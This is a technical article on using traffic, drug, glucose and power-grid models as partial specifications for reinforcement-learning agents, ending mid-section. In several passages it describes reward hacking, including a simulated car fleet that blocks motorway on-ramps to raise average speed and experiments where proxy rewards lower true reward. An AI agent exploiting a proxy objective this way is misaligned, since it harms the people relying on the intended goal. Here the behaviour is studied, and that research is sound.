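# Scientific Models as Partial Specifications of Acceptable Behaviour for Learned Agents

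## What does it mean to specify an agent's behaviour with a scientific model?

A mechanistic model is a set of equations or rules describing how a system works, built by hand rather than learned from data. Traffic engineers use such models to predict where cars will bunch and jam, pharmacologists to predict how much of a drug remains in the blood, and power engineers to predict how electricity divides among the lines of a grid. People already act on these predictions. *Clinical Use of Bayesian Model-Informed Precision Dosing in Routine Practice* (Alghamdi, 2026) found fifteen studies of hospitals that set doses with model-based software in ordinary care, and eleven of those studies concerned the antibiotic vancomycin.

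Researchers now also train computer programs, called agents, to control these systems, whether by driving cars, giving insulin or switching power lines. Somebody has to tell the agent which behaviour is acceptable. People can judge what the agent does, or they can use a scientific model to predict the results of its decisions and set a limit on the prediction. Both methods produce a specification, which defines acceptable or better behaviour precisely enough to compute with. A specification built on a scientific model is almost always partial, meaning that it settles some questions about behaviour and leaves others open.

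### Policies and rewards

Most of these agents learn by reinforcement learning. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The rule by which it chooses actions is its policy, usually a neural network. Training changes the policy so as to raise the total reward the agent can expect:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

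Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, $T$ is the number of steps, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later rewards.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat. The state is the room temperature, the action is to turn the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. The agent starts by switching the heater at random and learns a sensible rule, such as turning it on below 70°F. Physics determines how fast the room warms, but the designer chooses the two-degree band, which can't be derived from studying heat flow.

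In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) express this separation by writing $\mathcal{M} \setminus r$ for an environment with states, actions and dynamics but no reward function. They also distinguish the true reward, which is the objective people hold but cannot fully write down, from the proxy reward, which is used to train the agent. A proxy is misspecified if the policy that scores best on it earns less true reward than the best policy available. Their example is a fleet of self-driving cars that blocks motorway on-ramps because its proxy reward is average speed, which is a case of reward hacking.

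### Rewards from human comparisons

Where nobody can write a good reward by hand, developers often learn one from human feedback. A person sees two trajectories, that is, two recorded courses of behaviour, and picks the better one. The usual way to turn many such choices into a reward is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that each trajectory has a hidden score and that people choose the higher-scoring one most of the time:

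$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If the two scores are equal, each trajectory has a 50% chance of being chosen. If $A$ scores two points higher, its chance is about 88%. Training adjusts a neural network, the reward model, so that its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, training minimises $-\log P(\text{chosen preferred to rejected})$, a penalty that is small when the network ranks the pair as the person did and large when it reverses that ranking. The agent then trains on the network's scores.

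The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding ten points to every trajectory's score changes none of the probabilities. As the statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains, comparisons can therefore identify only differences in reward. This matters for safety because someone who compares two overdoses will still prefer one of them, and the data will record it as the winner. Lambert makes the same point about text, noting that the chosen answer is the better of those on offer and may still be wrong. Ratings on a fixed scale would provide an absolute level, but models are commonly trained on rankings.

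Comparisons are also expensive. Lambert puts the cost of preference data for language models at hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars, and counts a six-week contract of about $500,000 as small. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) describes a further difficulty for agents that act in the physical world. Learning what people dislike requires examples of bad behaviour, and collecting those from real patients or roads is unsafe. Each new round of comparisons also requires training the policy again.

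A simulator is a program that runs a model forward in time so that an agent can act in it. Using one removes the danger to patients, but someone must still judge whether the simulated result is good. In one of the glucose-control tasks in that paper, a single trajectory has 5,760 steps, and the agent observes 96 numbers at each step.

### Why these systems are hard to judge by eye

The amount of a drug in the body depends on how much has gone in and how much has come out, like the water in a bathtub. People are bad at working this out. *Experience in a Climate Microworld* describes an experiment in which researchers showed graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology a picture of a bathtub, with graphs of the inflow and outflow, and asked them to sketch the water level over time. Fewer than half got it right, although the patterns were simple. According to *Understanding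 patterns of accumulation*, studies have found that graphs of inflow and outflow do not necessarily improve people's estimates.

*Individualization of piperacillin dosage based on therapeutic drug monitoring* (Haefliger, Mina and colleagues, 2025) compared dosing specialists at a Swiss university hospital with model-based software. The hospital aims to keep the trough of the antibiotic piperacillin, its lowest concentration between two doses, between 8 and 32 mg/L. Across 80 courses of treatment, doses from the standard chart put 32% of troughs in that range. After one blood measurement, the specialists adjusted the dose by judgement, and the share rose to 55%. Software that combined the same measurement with a model of the drug would have reached 83%, but the researchers calculated all three shares with the software's own model, which favours the software. *Prospective validation of a model-informed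 precision dosing tool for vancomycin treatment* (Kalamees, Soeorg and colleagues, 2024) tested model-based dosing on newborn babies and found 62% on target, compared with 37% among earlier patients.

Intuition fails on power grids for a different reason. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, explains that electricity spreads over every available path according to physical laws, so an operator cannot send power from a chosen generator to a chosen customer. Operators can, however, change the paths by disconnecting a line or by splitting a substation so that its lines meet at two points instead of one. A substation that connects $N$ elements allows up to $2^N$ such arrangements, according to *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2025). One substation with ten elements can therefore have up to 1,024 arrangements,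 and two can have more than a million combined. Operators today choose among these by hand, based on past practice, and *RL2Grid* (2025) notes that nobody has a workable method for finding the best arrangement of a large grid.

Strengthening even a single line in a power grid can increase the load on another. In *Understanding Braess' Paradox in power grids*, Schäfer, Pesch and colleagues (2022) built a small laboratory grid of two generators and two motors and strengthened one of its lines. The load fell on the neighbouring line but rose on a line further away that was already the busiest in the grid. They also found the effect in Germany's approved grid plans, where a new direct-current link from Emden to the Ruhr would badly overload an existing line near Emden unless the builders reinforce that line first. Someone shown a map of the grid with one line made thicker would very likely have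 approved the change, whereas the power-flow equations correctly predicted the laboratory result.

None of these researchers asked people to rate an agent's plans, so the evidence on raters is indirect. It does suggest that predicting a plan's consequences is the hard part of judging it, and that a model does this part well.

### A specification in four parts

It helps to divide a specification that rests on a model into four parts:

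- a model that predicts what follows from a policy;
- the outcomes that someone reads off the prediction, such as a drug's trough or the load on a line;
- an acceptability criterion, the limit or score applied to those outcomes;
- the validated range, meaning the conditions and uses for which somebody has checked the model's predictions against observations.

The division is a way of organising the subject, not an established theory. Its nearest precedent is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, in which Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that checks the agent against both. Their safety specification covers both the outcomes and the criterion. They do not list the validated range as a component, but they require developers to represent the domain in which a world model applies, and they want the model to be open to audit or monitoring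 while the system runs.

In symbols, let $c$ stand for the circumstances, including the way staff use the model. The model $M$ predicts a course of events $M(\pi, c)$, the function $h$ picks out the outcomes of interest, $A$ is the set of acceptable outcomes and $V$ is the validated range. Then:

$$\text{verdict}(\pi, c) = \begin{cases} \text{acceptable} & \text{if } c \in V \text{ and } h(M(\pi,c)) \in A \\ \text{unacceptable} & \text{if } c \in V \text{ and } h(M(\pi,c)) \notin A \\ \text{unknown} & \text{if } c \notin V \end{cases}$$

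One example is a piperacillin model that treats the body as a single well-mixed volume and takes the patient's weight and kidney function as inputs. The outcome is the trough concentration, and the criterion is that it falls between 8 and 32 mg/L. In this example, the validated range covers the patients Haefliger and colleagues studied, who were adults receiving the drug in separate short infusions and not on dialysis.

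Suppose an agent proposes two dosing schedules for such a patient, both with a predicted trough of 16 mg/L. This specification rates them as equally good, as it does any two policies with the same value of $h$, however else they differ. One schedule might require a continuous infusion, which ties up a dedicated line into a vein. The hospital prefers short infusions for that reason, but the trough doesn't reflect the difference. It also doesn't show whether the patient has an allergic reaction or whether the infection clears up, and the researchers themselves ask for trials that measure clinical results as well as concentrations.

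Now suppose the patient's kidneys fail and dialysis begins. The equations will still produce a trough, but nobody has checked whether it is right for such a patient. The trial protocol in *Impact of model-informed precision dosing in adults receiving vancomycin via continuous infusion* (Van Wynsberge, Grootaert and colleagues, 2024) lets staff stop using the dosing model and return a patient to standard care if the patient needs dialysis or develops severe kidney injury. *RLang* (Rodriguez-Sanchez, Spiegel and colleagues, 2023), a language for giving an agent incomplete knowledge of its task, builds the same idea into software.

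 A query about anything the programmer left out returns a flag that means "unknown". Equations have no such flag unless somebody adds one.

A model is validated for particular uses as well as particular patients. Before relying on the piperacillin model, Haefliger and colleagues tested it on data from 76 patients at their hospital and found an average bias of only 6%. Yet when the software had only patients' characteristics and no blood measurement, it predicted a median trough of 3.7 mg/L, compared with a measured 24.6 mg/L. Doses based on these predictions would have been far too high, and only 29% of troughs would have been in the target range, fewer than with the standard chart. With one blood measurement added, the same model gave the 83% reported above.

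### Omission and model error

The two gaps in the piperacillin example lead to two kinds of failure. An omission occurs when something people care about is absent from the model or the objective, as with the line into the vein. Model error is a difference between what the model predicts and what the real system does, as with the trough of 3.7 mg/L. A missing mechanism that makes the predicted concentration wrong counts as model error, while a missing outcome that people value is an omission even if every prediction is right.

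*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) compares errors in a simulator, which stands in for the true world, with errors in a learned reward, which stands in for what people want. An agent that exploits the simulator's errors falls into the "reality gap", while exploiting the reward's errors is reward hacking. The mathematics is much the same in both cases, but the means of detection differ. A blood test can expose model error, but measuring the trough level cannot show that the trough was the wrong thing to care about, so the paper uses human feedback to find errors in the reward.

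### Four uses of a model

Agents can train inside a model, as they do in Grid2Op, a simulator that advances a power grid in five-minute steps. A model can also supply the reward, when a program scores the predicted outcomes and the agent learns from the score. It can be used to filter actions, and many methods for grid control simulate candidate actions before committing to one, according to *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026). A model can also be the basis for a proof, as in the scheme of Dalrymple and colleagues, where the verifier certifies that the agent meets the safety specification relative to the world model.

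A simulator used only for training is not a specification, because it has no acceptability criterion. For example, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) pair each of three simulators, of blood glucose, motorway traffic and a pandemic, with two reward functions from an earlier benchmark. One glucose reward puts the patient's health risks first, while the other prioritises reducing the cost of treatment and the risk of death. One traffic reward balances speed against safe distances, and the other counts only speed. One pandemic reward weighs the strictness of lockdowns against infections, and the other favours strict, steady lockdowns even when infections are low. Each simulator's rules stay the same under either reward, but an agent could learn quite different behaviour from each. Some simulators include part of a criterion, such as the operating limits encoded in grid simulators, but people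 chose those limits too.

People can also judge what behaviour is acceptable while a simulator predicts its consequences. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis and Freeman (2026) first learn a simulator from records of past behaviour. A person then plays in it to produce example trajectories, and preferences among these, with reasons attached, train the reward model. The trial and error happens in the simulator rather than the real world. *RENEW* (2026) instead uses people's comparisons to correct a learned model's predictions of what will happen, and doesn't ask them about the task objective.

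## What do traffic, drug and grid models say about acceptable behaviour, and who sets the limits?

Simulators don't include a criterion for acceptable behaviour, so someone has to supply one. In traffic, drug and power grid models, it is usually easy to separate the equations' predictions from that criterion. The separation is less obvious in a well-known diabetes model, where a term named "risk" describes ordinary physiology, and in one international regulation, which uses a model of a driver as its limit.

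### Traffic

Many traffic simulators represent a jam as the combined result of individual drivers following one another. A common rule for this is the Intelligent Driver Model, which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, compared with recordings from German motorways. It computes a car's acceleration $\dot{v}$ from its speed $v$, the gap $s$ to the car in front and the closing speed $\Delta v$:

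$$\dot{v} = a\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\delta} - \left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

On an empty road, the term $(v/v_0)^\delta$ reduces the acceleration to zero as the car reaches the speed its driver wants. The term $(s^*/s)^2$ makes the car brake when the gap is too small. Here $s^*$ is the gap the driver wants, which grows with speed and grows further if the car is closing in on the one ahead. Treiber and colleagues used these values:

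| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $v_0$ | desired speed | 120 km/h |
| $T$ | desired time gap to the car in front | 1.6 s |
| $a$ | maximum acceleration | 0.73 m/s² |
| $b$ | comfortable braking | 1.67 m/s² |
| $\delta$ | how sharply acceleration falls near the desired speed | 4 |
| $s_0$ | gap when standing still | 2 m |

When a car travels at 72 km/h, 36 metres behind another at the same speed, its desired gap is 34 metres and its acceleration is almost zero. If the car in front is 18 km/h slower, the desired gap rises to 79 metres and the following car brakes at about 2.9 m/s².

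The values in the table describe how people usually drive. At the acceleration listed, a car takes 45 seconds to reach 100 km/h from rest. An average car can do it in 10 to 20 seconds, but drivers don't usually accelerate that hard. The time gap is also an estimate of usual behaviour, and Treiber and colleagues note that it is slightly shorter than the 1.8 seconds German authorities suggest. The model reproduced the main kinds of jam in the recordings, at least qualitatively. The researchers represented bottlenecks, such as a closed lane or a hill, by changing only $T$. A simulation that matches German traffic therefore includes drivers who follow more closely than the authorities advise.

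Such a simulation gives travel times, gaps and braking, and different people decide what is acceptable for each. No law fixes a maximum commute, so the researcher who writes the reward chooses how much a saved minute is worth. Limits on gaps and braking more often come from regulators. UN Regulation 157, on cars that keep their own lane on motorways, treats braking harder than 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. It also sets a minimum time gap, which in the text that Lexploria reproduces rises from 1.0 second at 7.2 km/h to 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h. The German model also uses 1.6 seconds, but as a description of how drivers behave. Traffic data can support that description, but they can't show that the law should require that gap.

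The model also limits what a criterion can refer to. The version that Treiber and colleagues tested has a single lane and identical cars, and its braking term prevents collisions, so a criterion that counted crashes would always give zero.

### Drugs and blood glucose

Drug models divide the body into compartments and treat each one as a well-mixed tank. With one compartment, the amount of drug $A$ and its concentration $C$ follow:

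$$\frac{dA}{dt} = R(t) - kA, \qquad C = \frac{A}{V}$$

$R(t)$ is the rate at which the drug enters, $V$ is the volume it spreads through, and $k$ is the rate of removal, equal to the volume of blood that the body clears per hour divided by $V$. Suppose a single 4-gram dose enters a volume of 20 litres and the kidneys clear 10 litres an hour. The concentration starts at 200 mg/L and falls to 10 mg/L after six hours, which is inside the Swiss hospital's range of 8 to 32 mg/L for piperacillin. If the kidneys work at half that rate, the concentration after six hours is still 45 mg/L, above the range. The equation gives these concentrations, but doctors chose the range by weighing the risk of an untreated infection against the risk of side effects.

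Blood glucose usually needs more compartments, because insulin acts slowly and in several places. The simplest of the main models has only two equations, according to *Evaluating Deep Q-Learning Algorithms for Controlling Blood Glucose*, while another, the Hovorka model, has five compartments. The UVA/Padova simulator, which the US Food and Drug Administration accepted in 2008 as a substitute for animal trials, is larger still. Pompa, Panunzi and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison among three maximal mathematical models of the glucose-insulin system*, set out its equations in full. Two of them track the glucose in blood plasma, $G_p$, and in the tissues, $G_t$:

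$$\frac{dG_p}{dt} = EGP + R_a - U_{ii} - E - k_1 G_p + k_2 G_t$$

$$\frac{dG_t}{dt} = -U_{id} + k_1 G_p - k_2 G_t$$

Glucose enters the plasma from the liver ($EGP$) and from meals ($R_a$). The brain and red blood cells take it from the plasma at a constant rate ($U_{ii}$), and the kidneys excrete it when levels are high ($E$). The terms with $k_1$ and $k_2$ describe glucose moving between plasma and tissue, where insulin helps cells take it up ($U_{id}$).

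Other equations describe the insulin. An injected dose passes through two depots under the skin, and at the published rates insulin spends an average of about 55 minutes in the second alone. It then makes the tissues take up more glucose and the liver release less, each after another delay. An agent that waits for glucose to rise before giving insulin is therefore already late.

The formula for $U_{id}$ contains a quantity named "risk", which is zero when glucose is at or above its baseline and grows as glucose falls towards 60 mg/dL. It makes insulin more effective when glucose is low, so that levels drop further. Despite its name, it isn't a judgement about how bad low glucose is. *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system* explains that the developers added this effect in 2013 because the first version underestimated low glucose. According to *Cross-fusion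 of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*, the same meal produced the same glucose curve at breakfast, lunch and dinner until the 2017 version corrected this. Both changes improved the prediction without altering what counts as a good result.

Predictions also differ between models. Pompa and colleagues fitted three simulators to one healthy person's glucose test and estimated how much insulin would produce the measured curve. They got 2.3 units with the Hovorka model, 8 with an older model by Sorensen and 8.5 with UVA/Padova. The three fits had different numbers of adjustable parameters, and two of the models represent people with diabetes, so the comparison doesn't show which dose is right. But doctors who agreed on the target could still disagree more than threefold on the dose if they used different models. Pompa and colleagues also found that the Hovorka and UVA/Padova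 equations can make the liver's glucose production negative when insulin is very high, which is impossible.

### Scoring a glucose reading

The usual target range for blood glucose in people with diabetes is 70 to 180 mg/dL. *Diabetes Technology*, a review by Boris Kovatchev, calls these limits commonly accepted and attributes them to the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial, a large North American study. In 2019 an international panel of specialists agreed that most adults with type 1 diabetes should spend more than 70% of their time in this range and less than 4% below it.

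Physiology informs such numbers. In the UVA/Padova equations, for example, the kidneys begin to excrete glucose at about 180 mg/dL. The panel still had to decide how much time outside the range to tolerate, taking into account what patients can manage.

Time in range is a blunt measure. As *Simulation-Based Evaluation of Treatment Adjustment to Exercise in Type 1 Diabetes* points out, it does not distinguish low readings from high ones, so an hour at 50 mg/dL counts the same as an hour at 190. Kovatchev's risk function instead gives every reading $G$, in mg/dL, a score:

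$$r(G) = 10\left\{1.509\left[(\ln G)^{1.084} - 5.381\right]\right\}^2$$

For a reading of 50, the natural logarithm is 3.912, and raising it to the power 1.084 gives 4.387. Subtracting 5.381 leaves −0.994, and multiplying by 1.509 gives −1.500. Squaring that and multiplying by ten gives 22.5.

Other researchers have drawn the curve differently. *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients*, a study of reinforcement learning for insulin dosing, sets Kovatchev's function beside one by Magni, which has the same form but different constants: $10\{3.35506[(\ln G)^{0.8353} - 3.7932]\}^2$. The two give these scores:

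| Glucose (mg/dL) | Kovatchev | Magni |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22.5 | 50.3 |
| 112.5 | 0 | 2.1 |
| 180 | 7.7 | 3.1 |
| 400 | 57.0 | 50.3 |

Both functions penalise a fall more heavily than an equal rise. On Kovatchev's scale, a reading 62.5 mg/dL below the zero point scores 22.5, while one 62.5 above it scores about 7. This reflects the medical risks, since very low glucose can quickly make a person unconscious, whereas moderately high glucose does most of its harm over years. At the extremes, a reading of 400 is two and a half times as bad as one of 50 on Kovatchev's scale, but equally bad on Magni's. An agent trained on Kovatchev's function would accept some time at 50 to avoid the same amount of time at 400.

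The constants in Kovatchev's formula come from stretching the glucose scale until it is symmetrical. The ends of the measurable range, 20 and 600 mg/dL, both score 100, and the ends of the target range, 70 and 180, both score about 8. The equal risk of 70 and 180 follows from the target range the researchers started with, although a conference report, *10th Annual Symposium on Self-Monitoring of Blood Glucose*, presents it as something they determined. *Use of flash glucose monitoring for post-bariatric hypoglycaemia diagnosis and management*, a study of low glucose after weight-loss surgery, applied the same method to a target range of 70 to 140 and a sensor that reads from 40 to 500. This changed the constants, so a reading of 180 scores about 20 instead of 8.

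Some evidence suggests that the low side of the function measures a real danger. *Continuous Glucose Monitors and Activity Trackers to Inform Insulin Dosing* defines the low blood glucose index as the average score of all readings, with those above 112.5 counted as zero. According to *Diabetes Technology*, this index typically accounted for 40 to 55% of the variation in patients' significant low-glucose episodes over the next three to six months. That is a good result for a single number, but it doesn't establish how many high readings a patient should accept to avoid one low reading.

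### Power grids

Grid models start from two power-flow equations, which apply at every node $i$, a point where lines, generators or customers connect:

$$P_i = \sum_j V_i V_j \left(G_{ij}\cos\theta_{ij} + B_{ij}\sin\theta_{ij}\right)$$

$$Q_i = \sum_j V_i V_j \left(G_{ij}\sin\theta_{ij} - B_{ij}\cos\theta_{ij}\right)$$

$V_i$ is the size of the voltage at node $i$. The voltage alternates, and $\theta_{ij}$ is the difference in its timing between nodes $i$ and $j$, expressed as an angle. $G_{ij}$ and $B_{ij}$ describe the electrical properties of the network. $P_i$ is active power, which does useful work such as turning motors. $Q_i$ is reactive power, which flows back and forth as electric and magnetic fields build up and collapse. It does no work on average, but the voltage sags where there is too little of it.

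Computers solve these equations by repeated approximation, which is slow when an operator wants to compare thousands of cases. Engineers therefore often use a simplified version known as DC power flow. It assumes that every voltage is at its nominal value, that lines have no resistance and that the angles are small. The flow on a line with reactance $x_{ij}$ (its opposition to alternating current) is then:

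$$P_{ij} = \frac{\theta_i - \theta_j}{x_{ij}}$$

This version can't represent voltage changes or reactive power, because its assumptions remove both. Suppose a line with a reactance of 0.3 carries one unit of active power to a town, with all quantities measured as fractions of a standard value. DC power flow gives an angle of 0.3 radians and takes the voltage to be 100% of nominal, whether or not the town draws reactive power. With the full equations, the voltage in the town is 95% of nominal if it draws no reactive power and 82% if it draws 0.3 units.

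The difference matters because acceptable behaviour includes staying within voltage limits. On continental Europe's 400 kV network, the normal voltage range is 90 to 105% of nominal, so the second case breaks the rules. DC power flow alone can show that no line carries too much active power, but not whether the voltage is acceptable.

Neither version shows how frequency changes from second to second. For that, engineers use the swing equation:

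$$\frac{2H}{f_0}\frac{df}{dt} = P_m - P_e$$

Here $f$ is the frequency, $f_0$ is its nominal value (50 Hz in Europe), $P_m$ is the mechanical power driving the generators and $P_e$ is the electrical power drawn from them, both as fractions of the generators' total rating. $H$ measures inertia as the number of seconds the energy in the spinning machines could supply their full rated power. If a system rated at 300 GW with $H = 5$ suddenly loses 3 GW of generation, the frequency starts to fall by 0.05 Hz per second. With half the inertia, it falls twice as fast, and control systems have half as long to respond.

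The equation doesn't limit how far the frequency can fall, but European rules allow a lasting deviation of at most 0.2 Hz on the continental grid. The European Commission adopted this limit, along with limits on voltage, in 2017 as Regulation 2017/1485, which the association of transmission operators helped draft. In the United States, an industry body, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes the reliability standards and a federal commission approves them. Separate standards protect customers. The European standard EN 50160 requires 95% of the ten-minute average supply voltages in a week to be within 10% of nominal, so in normal operation the voltage may be outside that range for just over eight hours a week.

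Operators must also plan for failures. Under the N-1 rule, a grid must stay within its limits after losing any single element, such as a line, transformer or generator. Checking this for a grid with 1,000 elements takes about 1,000 power-flow calculations. Checking every pair of losses would take almost 500,000, and protecting against them all would require much more spare capacity. The equations can predict the effects of two failures as readily as one, but engineers and regulators settled on one because of the cost of extra security. The usual form of the rule also treats likely and unlikely failures alike.

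### A driver model written into law

UN Regulation 157 uses a model to set part of its limit on acceptable behaviour. The regulation covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake on motorways while the driver does something else. Where the text gives no specific figure for avoiding a collision, the system must do at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". Annex 3, the UN's guidance on critical traffic situations, turns this phrase into calculations for three situations: another car cuts into the lane, the car in front leaves the lane and reveals a slower one, or the car in front brakes suddenly.

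The annex's first driver model reacts in steps:

- it takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk, starting, in a cut-in, when the other car has drifted more than 0.375 metres sideways;
- it takes another 0.75 seconds to begin braking;
- it takes 0.6 seconds more to reach full braking of 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s².

Testers simulate this driver and the automated system in the same situations. If the driver avoids the crash, the system has to avoid it too. If the driver crashes, the regulation treats the collision as unpreventable, and the system only has to make it less severe.

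If a car doing 40 km/h cuts in front of one doing 60, the simulated reference driver in the faster car needs a gap of about 10 metres when the risk begins to avoid a crash. More than six of those metres go by before the brakes engage. Every extra tenth of a second of reaction time would add another 0.56 metres, so a standard based on a slower driver would excuse more crashes.

Most of the figures come from measurements, many of them Japanese, so the model predicts how a certain kind of person drives. The governments that negotiated the regulation decided which kind of person to copy. They chose a careful driver over an average one, and they could instead have demanded whatever the best available sensors and brakes can achieve.

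In 2022 the UN raised the standard by adding a newer driver model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, to the annex. The first model does nothing until it identifies danger and then brakes fully, whereas careful people slow down early. The newer one imitates them by responding to degrees of danger. It has the same 0.75-second delay, but brakes at up to 4 m/s² when a situation starts to look risky and at up to 6 m/s² when it becomes critical. Its developers compared four models with real traffic data and judged theirs the most suitable for separating preventable situations from unpreventable ones. They also found that anticipation greatly reduced the number of unpreventable situations. Some crashes that manufacturers could previously have called unavoidable therefore no longer count as such, although the physics of braking hasn't changed.

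The UN's newer rules on automated driving systems, which cover much more than motorway lane keeping, retain the benchmark in a looser form. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed amendment to the guidance, under which the competent and careful driver remains a general standard of comparison. Manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply it, taking national differences into account. They could use one or more methods, and the guidance would not presume any method to be better. This flexibility is useful because a single set of reaction times could hardly cover every street and junction, but it also gives manufacturers more say over the limit their cars have to meet.

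### Turning criteria into rewards

A limit gives a yes-or-no answer, while reinforcement learning needs a number at every step. Qian and Mitsch (2023), in *Reward Shaping from Hybrid Systems Models in Reinforcement Learning*, derived such numbers from a formally verified model, which comes with a mathematical proof that a controller following its rules stays safe. They adapted a model of train speed control to a simulated car. The main rule is that the car must brake fully once its distance from the next speed limit is no more than:

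$$S = \frac{v^2 - d^2}{2B} + \left(\frac{A}{B} + 1\right)\left(\frac{A}{2}\varepsilon^2 + v\varepsilon\right)$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $d$ is the next speed limit, $A$ and $B$ are the strongest acceleration and braking, and $\varepsilon$ is the time between decisions. The first term is the distance the car needs to slow down, and the second allows for what it might do before its next decision. In the experiment $A$ and $B$ were 3 m/s² and $\varepsilon$ was 0.1 seconds. With these values, a car doing 80 km/h must start braking 66 metres before a 40 km/h zone.

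To get a reward, Qian and Mitsch replaced each condition with a margin, which is positive when the car meets the condition and negative when it doesn't. When several conditions must hold at once, they used the smallest margin. But one margin may be in metres and another in metres per second, and the model doesn't specify how to convert between them. Qian and Mitsch note that the relative importance of the conditions isn't obvious from the model, so they added scaling functions by hand. One of these cubes larger speed violations, so exceeding the limit by 2 m/s counts as 8.

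They compared the resulting rewards with a hand-written one on a road with limits of 50, 80, 40 and 50 km/h. With the basic model-derived reward, training settled after 1,250 rounds instead of 3,000, although the two runs used different learning rates, which may explain part of the gain. The agents generally stayed further below the speed limit, but some drove too fast where the limit was about to drop. The proof applies to a controller that obeys the rule, whereas a reward only penalises breaking it.

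In a second set-up, the researchers kept the physics but changed which limit the rule referred to, so that a car had to meet each limit by the end of its zone instead of the beginning. When they also increased the weight on speed, the agent reached 80 km/h just as the 80 zone ended and entered the 40 zone too fast. They did this on purpose to show how strongly the rule influences behaviour. The result also shows how easily a formally checked model can reward bad driving if somebody connects it to the wrong limit.

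Ajeleye, Trivedi and Zamani (2025), in *Physics-Informed Reward Machines*, put a physical equation inside the reward itself. A reward machine is a small program that tracks which stage of a task the agent has reached and pays it accordingly. Theirs can also track quantities that change continuously. In one task, an agent on a grid has to collect coffee and mail and deliver them without bumping into any decorations, while the coffee stays above a set temperature. The machine computes the temperature from a law of cooling:

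$$\frac{d\psi_T}{dt} = -\alpha(\psi_T - T_e)$$

The coffee's temperature $\psi_T$ starts at 98°C, the surrounding temperature $T_e$ is 20°C, and $\alpha$ is 0.00033 per second. Because the machine's rules are known, the agent can also reuse each real step by working out what reward it would have earned at other stages of the task or with the coffee at other temperatures.

The agent reached the maximum reward in under 5,000 steps. The fastest method in earlier work with ordinary reward machines took about 20,000, but on a version of the task without the cooling law. The extra calculation raised average training time from 2.6 seconds to 14 seconds in this task, and from about two minutes to 53 minutes in a simulation of heated rooms.

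Physics may explain little of the improvement. At the published cooling rate and one second per step, an eight-step delivery cools the coffee by only about 0.2°C, so the temperature limit would rarely matter to an agent that takes a direct route. Ajeleye and colleagues also tested the method on a pair of water tanks, five heated rooms and a small road network. In those tasks, the equations inside the reward machine only measure how long ago something happened. The physics is in the simulated environment, and the reward depends on ranges and deadlines that the researchers chose, such as 19.5 to 20.5°C for all five rooms.

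## What goes wrong when the model is accurate but the objective leaves something out?

Researchers study omission on its own by treating a simulator as the real world. The simulator's predictions are then correct by definition, so any bad result must come from the reward. The researchers write two rewards, train an agent on one (the proxy), and score its behaviour on the other, which they declare to be the true reward. Outside an experiment, developers would have only the proxy score, which would rise during training.

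### Nine proxies in four simulators

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) reports the first systematic experiments of this kind. Three of its four simulators are scientific models: a motorway whose simulated people drive by the Intelligent Driver Model; a COVID-19 epidemic in a population resembling that of Austin, Texas; and a patient with type 1 diabetes. The fourth is Riverraid, an Atari game about flying a plane up a river.

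Pan and colleagues trained agents on nine proxy rewards. Some gave the right considerations the wrong weights. Others measured the wrong concept, such as average speed instead of commuting time. One had the wrong scope, because it measured speed only near a junction. For each proxy, they trained neural networks of many sizes, the largest with 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, and checked whether the true reward fell as the networks grew.

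| Simulator | Proxy | Error | True reward fell? | Abruptly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | penalises acceleration too little | weights | no | no |
| Traffic | penalises lane changes too little | weights | yes | yes |
| Traffic | speed instead of commuting time | concept | yes | yes |
| Traffic | speed near the junction only | scope | yes | yes |
| Pandemic | penalises illness too little | weights | no | no |
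| Pandemic | ignores political cost | concept | yes | yes |
| Riverraid | gives smooth movement too little weight | weights | no | no |
| Riverraid | penalises shooting | concept | no | no |
| Glucose | health risk instead of cost | concept | yes | no |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, abruptly in four of them. It fell in one of the four cases where the objective had the wrong weights, and in three of the four where it used the wrong concept. These hand-picked cases are too few to give a general rate, but they suggest that leaving a consideration out is more dangerous than misjudging its importance.

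The clearest example is the fleet of cars that blocks a motorway on-ramp. The agent sets the acceleration of a few automated cars among a larger number of simulated human drivers. It observes the position and speed of each car it controls and of the cars directly in front and behind. The true reward favours short commutes, while the proxy is the average speed of all the cars, which seems like a similar objective.

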